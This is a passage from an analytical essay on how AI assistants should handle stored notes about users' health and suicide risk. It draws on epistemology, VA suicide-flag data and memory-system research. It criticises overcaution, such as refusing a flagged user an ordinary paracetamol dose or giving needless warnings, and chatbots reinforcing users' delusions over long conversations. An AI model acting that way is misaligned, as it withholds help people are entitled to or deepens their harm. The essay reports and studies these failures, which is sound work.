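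When a system first treats a past problem as a current one, the designers may have made an innocent mistake. If they know this happens regularly and don't fix it, they are negligent. But negligence isn't prejudice, and Fricker has argued for keeping testimonial injustice a narrow concept. Many flagged users would therefore have a justified complaint that falls outside her definition. The definition fits better when a stereotype in the training text lowers the user's credibility, or when prejudice influenced who got the label, as may have happened with behavioural flags on Black patients' records.

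### Whether an accurate belief can wrong someone

A label can also be good evidence. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* points out that doctors couldn't diagnose anyone without reliable generalisations about patients. If an assistant gives the note about panic attacks only the weight it deserves, the user has no grounds for complaint on Fricker's account.

Some philosophers think that a well-supported belief can still wrong someone. Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, imagines a waiter called Spencer, who cites studies showing that Black diners in the United States tip less on average. When a Black diner sits down, Spencer expects a poor tip. Basu argues that Spencer wrongs the diner by believing this, even if he has read the statistics correctly and serves everyone equally well. People care about what others think of them as well as how others treat them. *How can beliefs wrong*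 (2020) similarly argues that it is insulting to believe privately that others are inferior because of their race or sex, even if they never find out.

In *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), Basu proposes that the amount of evidence needed to justify a belief depends on the moral stakes. By that standard, an assistant would need much stronger evidence to conclude that a user is imagining their symptoms than that they like the band Nirvana.

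In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre reject the idea that a belief can be a wrong in itself. They discuss a case close to a flagged user's. A man with a drinking problem has been sober for months. At a reception, a colleague spills wine on his sleeve, and when he gets home, his partner smells it and believes he is drinking again. The belief hurts him, and his partner seems to owe him an apology.

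Enoch and Spectre then change the example so that the partner becomes 80% confident that he is drinking, up from 10%, without concluding that he is. He would probably be hurt for the same reason. Requiring stronger evidence for belief doesn't help here, because the partner hasn't formed the belief. It is also hard to see why morality would require someone to ignore relevant evidence when deciding how confident to be.

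Going from 10% to 80% changes the odds from 1:9 to 4:1. By Bayes' rule, the smell of wine would justify that change only if it were 36 times as likely when he had been drinking as when he hadn't. That ratio seems too high after a party where wine was served. The partner may therefore have made an ordinary error of reasoning as well as, or instead of, a moral one.

According to Enoch and Spectre, any wrong lies in things connected to the belief. The partner may have owed him a chance to explain, or should have looked for more evidence first. *Doxastic Morality* (2018) is also sceptical that moral rules apply directly to beliefs, though it takes the worries behind that idea seriously.

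For AI assistants, Enoch and Spectre's view is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on whether a program has beliefs. It also avoids a common objection to Basu's view, that people can't choose what they believe and so can't have a duty to believe otherwise. Designers can choose what an assistant stores and whether it asks a question before relying on a label. Both views support asking the user on the stairs whether the tightness stops when they rest, as long as the answer can change the assistant's conclusion.

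The comparison with Spencer is also imperfect, because an assistant has a better reason to consider the label than Spencer has to consider race. Panic attacks can cause a tight chest, whereas a diner's skin colour doesn't cause a bad tip. But the diner hasn't told Spencer anything about tipping, while the user has described the symptom in detail. An assistant that relies on the label over that description ignores better evidence about the user.

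### How much to defer to the user

Some conditions make people less reliable when they describe themselves. Kidd and Carel accept this for dementia, psychosis and certain brain injuries, and Nielsen and colleagues think writers on epistemic injustice often give it too little weight. Fricker's main examples concern race and sex, which don't affect anyone's ability to give an accurate account.

Crichton and colleagues recommend believing psychiatric patients unless there is good reason not to. They point out that an impairment rarely affects everything a person says. Someone with mild dementia may forget last week but still describe the present well, and someone with schizophrenia can have one delusion and be right about other things. *Spiritually significant hallucinations* cites a more modest proposal by the philosopher Anna Drożdżowicz. She proposes that clinicians have a duty to ask for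 patients' first-hand accounts unless something more important takes priority, though they don't have to agree with what they hear.

A good reason to doubt a statement has to concern that statement. Someone who denies having suicidal thoughts may still be at risk, but that is no reason to doubt them when they say they have a toothache. A gambling disorder may be a reason to check what someone says about their losses, but not what they say about knee pain.

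An assistant usually has weaker grounds for doubt than a clinician. A psychiatrist can assess whether a patient is confused today, while an assistant's note such as "User has had psychosis" may describe an episode from years ago. But the assistant is also more likely to miss real confusion. When a mistake would be dangerous, it could suggest that someone else check a detail, such as which tablets the user has already taken, without treating everything the user says as unreliable.

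### Taking care without disbelief

A pharmacy that limits how much paracetamol anyone can buy is taking a precaution without doubting any customer's word. An assistant can do much the same. If a user with a suicide risk flag asks how much paracetamol to take for toothache, the assistant could believe them about the toothache, give the normal dose and daily maximum, suggest a dentist and ask how they are coping. If it refuses because it assumes the toothache is a pretext, it is disbelieving them.

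In one case described by Crichton and colleagues, hospital staff and a community nurse both thought a young man was at risk, but disagreed about whether to take his word. He had stood near the edge of a cliff for about an hour until passers-by called the police. He agreed to go into hospital, but the staff didn't trust him to stay voluntarily and had him detained. His community nurse told a tribunal that he had gone to the same cliff many times and had been a voluntary patient before. She accepted that he would always be at some risk of harming himself, but argued that his friends, family and care team could manage it without detention. The tribunal ended the detention.

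Goel and colleagues found that models can take precautions without imposing an explanation of the user's distress. When given instructions developed with a clinician, the models provided crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies. The share of replies that attributed distress to identity fell to 0.3% in one set of posts and 0.8% in the other. But the models also mentioned identity less overall, so they may have left it out where it mattered.

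Precautions can still show that an assistant isn't listening. A participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues told an assistant that a condition left them unable to stand, then asked about a medication. The assistant warned them not to stand up too quickly. The participant suspected the warning was there to protect the company, and suggested a setting that would let users turn off warnings they didn't need. For a user flagged for suicide risk, such a setting could remove a warning that matters. But if the user explains that they were asking about a friend, and the assistant has no evidence against this, it should at least become less cautious. If nothing the user says can change its caution, the assistant is treating them as though it doesn't believe them, however kindly it words its replies.

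## What happens after a risk flag is removed

A mistaken risk flag can make an assistant doubt a user for months, but if the flag is correct, removing it can leave the user without help while they are still in danger.

Suppose a user writes in April that they have been planning to end their life, and in June asks whether they can take a sleeping tablet after drinking. An assistant that has kept a note from April has good reason to ask how they are, while one without the note would see an ordinary question about a medicine. The user may never mention April again, out of shame or because they assume the assistant already knows. If the assistant asks, they may say they are fine, as many suicidal people in Obegi's review did. Deleting the note therefore means the person in danger has to raise the subject again, and many won't. The same argument supports OpenAI's safety summaries, which made responses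 safer in the company's own tests.

The argument's strength depends on how long the danger lasts. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the hospital system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), has unusually good evidence on this. It has flagged patients at high risk of suicide since 2008, and its researchers have counted the suicides that occurred after flags were set and after they were removed.

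### The veterans' flag

Hein, Peltzman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients* that a clinician who is worried about a patient refers them to the hospital's suicide prevention coordinator, who reviews the case and decides whether to set the flag. The usual grounds are a verified recent suicide attempt, serious current thoughts of suicide, or warning signs such as a threat of self-harm. Once set, the flag appears whenever a clinician opens the patient's record.

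A flag also brings extra care. Under rules that followed a 2017 inspection, a flagged patient should have a written safety plan within seven days and at least four mental health visits within 30 days. The plan lists ways of coping and people to contact in a crisis.

The coordinator has to review each flag at least every 90 days, consulting the patient's clinicians and reassessing the risk. Flags don't expire, so a flag stays if nobody reviews it. In the period that Hein and colleagues studied, flags lasted 185 days on average. Since 2020, removing one has required documented evidence that the risk has fallen, a check of the patient's record and a completed safety plan. The coordinator must then contact the patient every month for a year.

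*Managing Risk and Care* (2025), an article about VA flags of all kinds, gives a review interval of two years. The VHA's 2010 directive set that interval for flags about violent behaviour, whereas the VA's inspectors expect staff to review suicide flags every 90 days. The article also reports that about 20,000 flags of all kinds were active in November 2025, and that the VA had no central data on how often staff remove them.

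The 2010 directive, reprinted in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Patient Record Flags (PRF) User Guide* (2013), gives reasons for not leaving flags in place too long. A flag works only while flags are rare enough for a busy clerk to notice, so overusing one kind weakens them all. Flags also stigmatise patients and reveal private information to anyone who opens the record. Users may well tire of an assistant that keeps offering them a crisis line, even though a language model isn't subject to alert fatigue as a clerk is.

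### Suicide rates before and after removal

Hein and colleagues followed 47,015 veterans who received a new flag between 2014 and 2016. Staff later removed the flag for 41,251 of them. The table shows suicides per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person followed for one year.

| Period | After staff set a flag | After staff removed it |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 2,058 | 600 |
| First two months | 1,521 | 553 |
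| First six months | 866 | 459 |
| Full year | 682 | 408 |

The researchers compared both rates with those of VHA patients who had no flag. They used hazard ratios, which express how many times faster deaths occur in one group than another. After adjustment for age, sex, race and ethnicity, the hazard ratio was 21.00 in the year after staff set a flag and 12.43 in the year after they removed it.

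Each row of the table includes the dangerous first weeks, which makes the later months look worse than they were. Based on the death counts, the death rate for the last ten months alone was roughly 500 after a flag was set and 370 after removal, so most of the difference between the two full-year rates comes from the first two months.

Suicide risk follows a similar course after people leave a psychiatric hospital. Chung, Ryan and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide Rates After Discharge From Psychiatric Facilities*, pooled 100 studies and found a rate of 1,132 per 100,000 person-years in the first three months. The rate was 654 in studies that followed patients for three months to a year, and 277 in studies longer than ten years, still many times the rate in the general population. About 40% of the newly flagged veterans had been admitted to a psychiatric ward in the previous 30 days, so part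 of the drop in suicide risk after flagging is probably the usual drop after a hospital stay.

The veterans' figures can't show whether removing a flag changes anyone's risk. Staff were supposed to remove flags from patients who were doing better, which would lower the rate after removal even if the flag had no effect. Flagged patients also received extra care, and without it their rate might have been higher than 682. Hein and colleagues point out that to measure a flag's effect, researchers would have to compare flagged patients with unflagged patients at equal risk.

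The two columns also overlap. Everyone whose flag was removed had earlier been in the newly flagged group, and because the average flag lasted about six months, much of the year after flagging was spent without one. The rate after removal also covers only veterans whose most recent flag change was the removal. It leaves out those whose flags had to be restored, who were probably in more danger than the rest.

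Users of an AI assistant may differ from these veterans even more. About 40% of the new flags came within 30 days of a documented suicide attempt, and a coordinator had reviewed the referrals. By contrast, a safety summary can be based on a model's reading of a few messages, perhaps from someone asking about a friend. If half the users with a summary had an ordinary risk of suicide and the other half resembled the veterans, the average risk across all these users would be little more than half the veterans' risk.

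### A high risk that most people survive

A rate of 408 per 100,000 person-years means that about 0.4% of people die by suicide within a year. The number of deaths gives the same result:

$$\frac{166}{41{,}251} \approx 0.4\%$$

About four in every 1,000 veterans died by suicide in the year after staff removed their flag. The unadjusted hazard ratios imply a rate of about 32 per 100,000, or about one person in 3,000, among patients without a flag. The risk after removal was roughly 12 times as high but still small in absolute terms.

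Of the 1,000 people flagged, some of the 996 who did not die by suicide may have attempted it, and others may be alive because a coordinator kept calling, so their flags were not necessarily mistakes. Still, keeping every flag for another year would mean keeping many for each death it might prevent. If the extra year prevented one in ten of the deaths, an invented figure, the VHA would have to keep about 2,500 flags to save one life.

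That could easily be worthwhile if a flag meant a monthly phone call. It would be harder to justify if 2,500 people couldn't get a direct answer about painkillers for a year, especially since some of them might stop asking for help. The same mortality figures can therefore support keeping one kind of flag and dropping another, depending on how each affects the people flagged.

Most suicides happen among people without a flag. The 7.45 million VHA patients with no flag would have had roughly 2,400 suicides in a year of follow-up at a rate of 32 per 100,000, compared with 316 among the newly flagged. Flagged patients were at much higher risk, but there were about 160 times as many patients without a flag.

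This is one reason to be wary of sorting people into risk groups. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for health services in England, advises clinicians not to use risk scales, or categories such as low, medium and high, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also advises against using them to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. NICE wants the assessment to focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

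The veterans' flag is a risk category that the VHA uses to decide who gets extra care. This conflicts with NICE's approach less than it seems to, because the VHA can add visits for patients with a flag without reducing care for patients without one. NICE is concerned about staff treating "low risk" as a reason to offer less care. An assistant would make that mistake if it assumed that a despairing message was probably not serious because there was no safety summary.

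### How hospitals decide to remove a flag

VA facilities have often failed to document timely reviews of these flags or their reasons for keeping or removing them. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Programs in Veterans Health Administration Facilities* (2017) examined 1,175 patient records from 28 facilities. Inspectors found no documented review in the previous 120 days for 25.4% of flagged outpatients, even after allowing an extra month because of confusion about the 90-day rule. Of the records with a review, 14.5% gave no reason for keeping or removing the flag.

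Researchers later examined 224 removals and found only minimal documentation in 98 of them (43.8%). The decisions may still have been sound, since a coordinator may have talked to the patient at length and written down little. But the next clinician can't tell a considered removal from a careless one if the record gives no reasons.

The 2017 inspection also found that 13.6% of high-risk inpatients had no flag. Clinicians' explanations included reluctance to label patients, fear of liability and the extra work. The reluctance is understandable, since labels can make later care worse, but patients without a flag could miss the follow-up that came with it.

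The VA Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Deficiencies in Mental Health Care Prior to a Death by Suicide* (2019) shows how a removal can go wrong. Staff in San Diego removed a patient's risk flag in spring 2018. The coordinator who requested the removal had last spoken to the patient more than two months earlier, and later calls had gone unanswered. The patient had no appointments booked. The coordinator did not consult the people treating the patient, and the VHA had no criteria for such decisions at the time.

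That summer, the patient came to the emergency department with suicidal thoughts, declined a hospital bed and went home with a follow-up plan. They died by suicide within weeks. The inspectors did not conclude that the removal caused the death. The patient had told the emergency staff about the danger, and the staff kept them under constant observation, so a flag might have changed little that night. It might have mattered more in the spring, by giving the coordinator a reason to keep trying to reach the patient.

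In Shreveport, Louisiana, staff removed a patient's risk flag after 82 days, although the patient had attempted suicide twice while in hospital. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Noncompliance with Suicide Prevention Policies at the Overton Brooks VA Medical Center* (2024) reports that two calls had gone to voicemail and that nobody consulted the patient's clinicians. When asked how the team knew the risk had fallen, the manager said that nothing in the record suggested "otherwise". But the record was unlikely to show continuing risk, because the patient had had no outpatient mental health appointments since leaving hospital, even though policy required one every month while the flag was active.

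An assistant could make the same mistake by dropping a flag because the user hasn't mentioned suicide lately. That silence is mildly reassuring if the user has been chatting every day about work and friends, but it means almost nothing if they haven't opened the app for six weeks.

The latest of these inspections involves both forgetting and overshadowing. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Care Provided to a Patient Who Died by Suicide* (2026) describes a patient in Illinois with chronic back pain and depression. Staff set a suicide flag in 2022, removed it in early 2023, restored it that summer and removed it again in early 2024. The patient died that spring. Nobody had told the patient when the flag was set or removed, and because of a procedural error the record contained no note explaining the last removal. The inspectors thought that not knowing about the flag may have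 discouraged the patient from engaging fully with staff.

The same patient had reported 18 falls at home over about six years, 16 of which involved a blow to the head or a loss of consciousness. The family doctor believed back pain was causing the falls and that treating it would resolve them. A nurse attributed them to seizures, also wrongly. Nobody arranged a full brain injury assessment, and a community hospital diagnosed a traumatic brain injury only after a fall in 2023. The inspectors don't use the term, but this looks like diagnostic overshadowing by a physical condition.

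The doctors had attributed too much to an old label, but afterwards they didn't add the brain injury to the patient's list of problems. This omission may have kept mental health staff from understanding what the patient could no longer do.

VHA rules require staff to tell patients about a suicide flag, and patients can ask for a correction. OpenAI describes no comparable procedure for safety summaries, so a user may also be unable to object when one disappears too soon.

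### Harm that builds up over weeks

The veterans' system begins with an event that somebody noticed, such as a suicide attempt or a threat. Some harm from chatbots may not begin with such an event. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Others may sleep less, see fewer people and spend more time with the chatbot, even though it never writes anything obviously dangerous.

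A user might ask one night for help staying awake to finish a project, mention a week later that friends have become tiresome, and ask a week after that whether a discovery they have made could be dangerous to share. No single message would justify alarm, but all three, with their dates, might justify asking about sleep and suggesting that the user talk to someone they trust. If the software discards each conversation when it ends, it will never have all three messages at once.

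Safety tests can miss such a pattern too. According to Morrin and colleagues, many tests judge a single reply, and newer ones often use conversations of about five turns, while harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges. They cite a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. They also describe an OpenAI test with conversations of up to 40 turns, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable.

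These examples support the claim that harm can be gradual, but they don't all support giving assistants more memory between conversations. The teenager's messages were alarming in themselves, and a model whose safeguards weaken over a long conversation needs better safeguards. No one knows how common the gradual cases are. Morrin and colleagues rely largely on press reports and clinicians' accounts, and they call for studies that link donated conversations to health records so that researchers can calculate rates.

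They also warn against judging a person's mental state from text alone. Two people can write much the same thing while one is calm and the other is close to collapse, and psychiatrists sometimes find that the patients at highest risk say the least. An assistant that searches months of chats for signs of decline would therefore raise false alarms and miss some of the people in most danger.

A risk flag would not help much with gradual harm. "User may be at risk" doesn't show whether someone is sleeping less than they were a month ago, whereas a few dated observations could. But those observations can also lead to overshadowing, since an assistant that has been watching for mania may see it in ordinary enthusiasm. Memory can also contribute to the harm directly. Morrin and colleagues want tests to check whether a chatbot recalls something the user said earlier, endorses it and then goes further.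 If a user is becoming delusional, an assistant that brings up last week's supposed discovery and praises it again could speed up the decline.

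## How long a note should last and what it should be allowed to affect

Designers have to decide how long a note about a user's vulnerability should last, because one kept too long can mislead the assistant and one removed too soon can leave the user without help. They also have to decide what the note can affect while it lasts, since a wrong note that prompts a kind question does less harm than one that stops the assistant from telling the user a painkiller dose.

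### Four rules for ending a label

The simplest rule is a fixed term, after which the software deletes the label whatever has happened since. OpenAI uses one for safety summaries but doesn't disclose its length. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted a similar timer for ordinary memory notes. A fixed term is easy to explain and works even if everyone forgets about the label. But it treats a user who recovered within a week the same as one who is still in danger on the last day.

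Gradual decay instead lowers a label's weight as it ages. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, describe a system that sorts facts about users into 11 categories, each with its own half-life. Before other adjustments, a fact that is $t$ days old and has a half-life of $h$ days has the weight

$$w(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

A note loses half its weight every 4 days if it concerns practical arrangements such as a flight, every 12 days if it concerns health, and every 19 days if it concerns identity. After three months, a health note would have about half a percent of its original weight. The system treats chronic conditions such as diabetes more like identity, and lets acute ones such as flu expire.

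Mullick and Tüzün wrote a test of 516 questions about which facts are still current. The system scored 76.9%, compared with 61% for the memory system Mem0. Replacing the categories with generic rules made no significant difference to that kind of score, but it raised the rate of made-up answers from 12.0% to 24.2%. Mullick and Tüzün set the half-lives by hand, so the 12 days are not an estimate of how long health problems last. For ten of the 11 categories, making the half-life four times longer or shorter barely changed which facts the system retrieved.

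Decay by category also depends on choosing the right category, and a note like "User has panic attacks" doesn't show whether the problem lasted a month or ten years. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) points out that the same type of information can be lasting for one user and temporary for another, so a system has to work out which it is from each person's history. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), decay by type of content helped with facts that go out of date, but it helped stronger models less and hurt performance on tasks that required consolidating facts.

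Once a decayed note reaches the model, it is ordinary text, and the model may give it full weight, so what matters is when the software stops inserting it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes deleting or archiving notes whose relevance falls below a single freshness threshold. If relevance depends only on age, this is equivalent to keeping notes for a fixed term. A single standard for every note also looks like a mistake, because Mullick and Tüzün found no single weight for age that both kept the lasting facts in their data and suppressed the outdated ones.

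A label that must be reviewed before renewal ends unless someone confirms that it still applies. The veterans' suicide flags, by contrast, are due for review every 90 days but stay in place if the review is missed. For flags about violence, the 2010 directive in the Department of Veterans Affairs' guide required a reminder 60 days before each two-year review and let patients request an earlier review.

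An AI company has no coordinator for each user, so the reviewer would have to be a model or the user. A model that sees only notes derived from the original label will probably renew it. The user is better informed, but may not welcome a question about panic attacks while writing a cover letter. It would be less intrusive to ask when the user next mentions a symptom that the label might explain.

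The remaining rule sets no expiry but restricts what the label can affect. It suits a penicillin allergy, which an assistant should remember for years but has no reason to use when discussing a landlord. The rule doesn't protect a user from a wrong label when their question falls within the permitted use. Designers can combine rules, as OpenAI does by keeping safety summaries for a limited time and using them only for serious safety concerns.

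### A calculation of how long to keep a flag

A simple model shows what the right length depends on. Let $p$ be the probability that a risk flag still holds, $B$ the benefit of being cautious with the user if it does, and $C$ the cost of being cautious if it doesn't. Keeping the flag is worthwhile while $pB > (1-p)C$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

In this invented example, a new flag has a 60% chance of being right, and that chance halves every three months. After $t$ months, $p = 0.6 \times 2^{-t/3}$, so the flag should last for

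$$t = 3\log_2\!\left(0.6\left(1+\frac{B}{C}\right)\right)$$

| Benefit of caution compared with its cost | Keep the flag while $p$ is above | Time until the flag ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times the cost | 4.8% | About 11 months |
| 5 times the cost | 16.7% | About 5.5 months |
| Equal to the cost | 50% | About 24 days |

If the harm is more than one and a half times the benefit, the system shouldn't set the flag at all, because even 60% is below the threshold.

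How much good a note does relative to its harm depends on how the assistant uses it. Asking someone how they are coping does little harm if they are fine, so a note that only prompts this question could reasonably last most of a year. Refusing to give the dose of a common painkiller does much more harm, because someone in pain goes without an answer. If the benefit of refusing only equals that harm, the note should stop justifying refusals within a month. It therefore makes more sense to give each use its own expiry date than to set one for the whole note.

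The periods in the table also depend on the starting probability that a flag is right. If only 30% of new flags are right, each period becomes three months shorter. The longest falls from 11 months to 8, the middle one falls from 5.5 to 2.5, and the flag with equal benefit and harm is never worth setting. A company would need to know how often its new flags are right to choose a sensible time limit, and OpenAI hasn't published that rate for safety summaries.

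### Lasting conditions, relapses and mistakes

The model is too simple in assuming that every flag becomes less likely to be true at the same steady rate. Some conditions hardly fade, and even suicide risk does not fall steadily. The rate among the veterans fell steeply in the first two months after flagging and more slowly after that.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 flagged users have a lasting condition, 40 have a problem that passes with a half-life of three months, and the system flagged the other 40 by mistake. Then

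$$p = 0.2 + 0.4 \times 2^{-t/3}$$

This starts at 60%, as before, but never falls below 20%. If the benefit of caution is 5 or 20 times its harm, the calculation never removes the flag, and the 40 people flagged by mistake keep theirs indefinitely. Asking them might distinguish them from the 20 people with a lasting condition, which waiting can't do.

Someone whose depression lifted in spring may relapse by autumn, so the probability that they are depressed can rise as well as fall over time. An assistant could keep a record of the earlier episode without treating it as current, and set a new flag if the user describes new symptoms.

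Only new information about the user should reset a note's expiry period, not another note in which the assistant repeats its own interpretation. In Mullick and Tüzün's system, how long a fact persists also depends on how often the system accesses it. If frequent use makes a note last longer, a wrong label the assistant keeps relying on could outlast a correct one it rarely needs.

A label that was wrong from the start needs correction, because the passage of time doesn't affect whether it was true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that long-running systems record both when a fact was true and when the system treated it as true. These records distinguish a label that is no longer true from one that never was. If the user on the stairs writes that the panic attacks stopped in May, the system should record an end date. If they were asking about their sister all along,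 it should remove the label and every note based on it. A correction tool like the one in *MemEvoBench* can't determine whose panic attacks these were without asking the user.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) warns that keeping a note in error can preserve outdated or sensitive information, while deleting one too early can remove context needed for safety. It recommends making both decisions auditable and, where possible, reversible. Reversible deletion makes sense when the software decides that a note has expired, but it is harder to reconcile with a user's own request to delete something, since a company that can restore the note hasn't erased it.

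### Keeping the user's own words

A date on a note records when the user said something, but not whether they described it as temporary. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models lose this information by giving them pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida", where the first wording suggests the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the three main models changed the first wording to something like "The user works at Corvida" and left the second as it was. They never made the opposite change alone.

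Memory systems that developers already use made the same change. With one model writing the notes, Mem0 removed "at the moment" from 104 of 128 notes and "for now" from 91, usually leaving a date as the only indication of time. In the same way, "I'm having panic attacks at the moment" could become "User has panic attacks".

The lost wording sometimes affected what a model did later. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user on 64% of the notes with "works" and 40% of those with "is working". Another model showed a smaller difference, others showed none, and one showed the reverse. In a further exploratory test, the difference in behaviour disappeared with free-text notes and returned with records that kept the user's words. Panthi and colleagues recommend storing those words. Their matched statements were about things like jobs, lodgings and vehicles, so it is a reasonable guess that health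 notes would benefit too.

Instructing the model to preserve the tense is less dependable than copying the user's sentence. The instruction eliminated the problem in two models and made it worse in two others. Copying doesn't rely on the model to paraphrase well, and it would also keep the doubt in "I think I had a couple of panic attacks", which the user on the stairs wrote. But a person's exact words about a crisis can reveal more than a paraphrase if someone else sees them, so the system should keep only the relevant sentence.

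Software should also enforce end dates itself. In one test by Panthi and colleagues, models used 59 or 60 of 60 facts after the month in which each was due to end. In another test, where the models were given the note's date and could answer "unknown", all three handled expired facts correctly. The two tests differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference helped. If the software removes an expired label before the model reads it, the result doesn't depend on how the model handles the date.

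Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which notes the system had inferred and how confident it was. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing where each note came from and holding new notes as pending until the user approves, edits or rejects them. This would let users catch mistakes, such as a question about a sister recorded as a fact about the user. But approving every note would be tiring, and they acknowledge that more control means more work for the user. Approval would be most useful for notes about health.

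### Stating what a note is for

A system could store each label with a purpose and insert it only when a conversation fits that purpose. The veterans' directive did this for patient flags, limiting them to immediate clinical safety and prohibiting their use for law enforcement or administration, so staff couldn't flag someone for an outstanding arrest warrant. A flag for violence could not by itself justify refusing care. Each flag had to describe the risk and what staff should do about it, without inflammatory labels.

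An assistant's note could specify how it should affect later responses. A note that says only "User may be suicidal" leaves this open, and the model may refuse every question about medicines. A better note would include the date and the user's words, and instruct the assistant to ask how the user is if they mention drugs or self-harm. It could also say that the assistant should not withhold ordinary safety information because of the note.

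Pulipaka and colleagues tested a looser version of this, in which models or filters used only the relevant notes. They also tried different instructions on five models. An instruction to ignore notes unless they were strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed helpful uses. An automated search found an instruction that balanced the two better. Under this instruction, models had to separate directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant notes, and never treat a user's beliefs as fact.

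That warning matters for a user who once wrote that their chest trouble was "always nerves". Having a second model choose which notes to insert barely reduced the tendency to agree with users' stored beliefs, perhaps because those beliefs were often on the same subject as the question. Relevance alone is therefore too weak a test for health labels. A note's purpose must also limit what the assistant can conclude from it. For example, the assistant could use a note about panic to suggest ways to cope with panic, but not to rule out a heart problem.

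### Reading the message without the note

Another safeguard is to have the model answer the new message before it sees the note. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this. They gave two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also ran each case without those details to see what the model would have decided.

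Telling the models to ignore the details, or to imagine not knowing them, moved their answers further on average from the answers they gave without the details. Supplying a redacted version later in the same conversation didn't work either. But when the models were shown the answer from a separate copy that had never received the details, both mostly accepted it, and the measurable bias towards particular groups disappeared.

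A model can still overrule its blinded copy. When the researchers asked two models to take sides in disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted its blinded copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Both models are now old, and the study didn't include health notes.

For the user on the stairs, one copy of the model would read only the message and list the possible causes, the questions to ask and how urgent the problem might be. A second copy would receive that list and the note about panic. The second copy could add causes or reorder them, but could drop a dangerous one only for a reason found in the user's own description. A similar arrangement could help a flagged user with toothache. The copy without the flag would give the ordinary dose, and the copy with it could add a question about how the user is coping.

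A note about past panic should sometimes change the assistant's answer, because a history of panic is evidence about the cause of a tight chest. In the earlier invented example, it properly lowered the probability of a heart problem from 60% to 43%. The loan decisions were different because race should make no difference to a loan, so the right target was the answer given without knowing race. Comparing answers with and without the note lets designers see how much it changed and look closely at cases where the answer with the note leaves out a dangerous cause that the other includes.

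This takes more computing and makes the user wait longer. It also doesn't work well if the message itself mentions the label. For example, software can't remove the mention of panic attacks from "this feels nothing like my panic attacks" without losing important information.

In that case, the assistant could still name at least one cause that the note doesn't suggest, and ask a question that helps distinguish it from the cause the note does suggest. For chest tightness, it would name narrowed arteries and ask whether the feeling stops with rest. Doctors do this as a small part of differential diagnosis. Neither Christian and Mazor nor Panthi and colleagues tested this step. The experiment by Isbell and colleagues gives it some indirect support, because mentioning depression had no detectable effect on physicians who ordered many tests. The step would achieve little if the assistant mentioned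 the heart but still gave the same breathing exercise, so a test should check whether the advice changes.

### A paired test for overshadowing

Researchers could test these safeguards by giving an assistant identical messages with and without a label. Yildirim's experiment on mental health disclosure is a useful model, since it kept the tasks the same and counted both harmful completions and refusals of harmless requests. A test for overshadowing would also need to include symptoms. It would need to count how often the assistant misses another explanation because of the label, and how often it misses a danger that the label should have alerted it to.

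| User's message | Stored label | What a poor answer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chest goes tight on the stairs | Panic attacks | A possible heart problem |
| Has toothache and asks about paracetamol | Mistaken suicide risk | The dose and the need for a dentist |
| Asks about taking a sleeping tablet after drinking | Planned suicide two months ago | A possible suicide risk |
| Has hardly slept for days and feels wonderful | Bipolar disorder | A possible manic episode |

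An assistant that ignored every label would do well on the first two cases and badly on the others. One that treated every user as suicidal would recognise the danger in the third case but fail the person with toothache. A single average would hide which kind of failure an assistant was making, so researchers should report the two separately.

Each message would need to be tested with no notes, with an unrelated note, and with the label. Yildirim found that even a short biography changed some models' behaviour, so without the unrelated note, researchers might mistake the effect of any added text for the effect of the label. Clinicians would decide beforehand what a good answer to each message has to include. The answers with and without the label needn't match, because the label should sometimes change a good assistant's advice. A scripted user should answer follow-up questions, so that an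 assistant gets credit for asking whether the tightness stops with rest.

Suppose researchers run 200 messages with and without the label, which suggests the wrong cause in each case. The assistant misses the real cause only with the label in 24 messages and only without it in 8. If the label had no effect, these 32 messages should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur by chance in about 0.7% of such tests. In this example, the label increases missed causes by a net 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points.

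Varying the date on the note would show whether a model gives less weight to a panic attack from three years ago than to one from last week. Comparing a note that paraphrases the user with one that quotes them would extend the work by Panthi and colleagues to health. The test could also include users who dispute a label, to check whether the assistant changes its answer. OpenAI used a similar pairing to test safety summaries in ordinary chats, but didn't report missed diagnoses.

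### A framework from people who work for a mental health company

*From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity* (Jewell et al., 2026) proposes different retention rules for different kinds of memory in mental health software. The software should date events, such as an argument, and give them less weight as they age. It should periodically reconfirm background facts, such as caring for a sick parent. It should normally keep information about the user's state, including acute risk, only for the current session, and keeping it longer should require an explicit reason and separate rules.

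Patterns, such as withdrawing from friends when under stress, have the strictest conditions. The system should treat a pattern as a candidate until it recurs across several sessions and has support from more than one source. Users' own reports should count for more than the software's inferences, and a session that contradicts the pattern should weaken it. Under these rules, a single remark about panic while moving house could not become an established pattern, but the system would have to avoid counting the assistant's own interpretations as recurrences.

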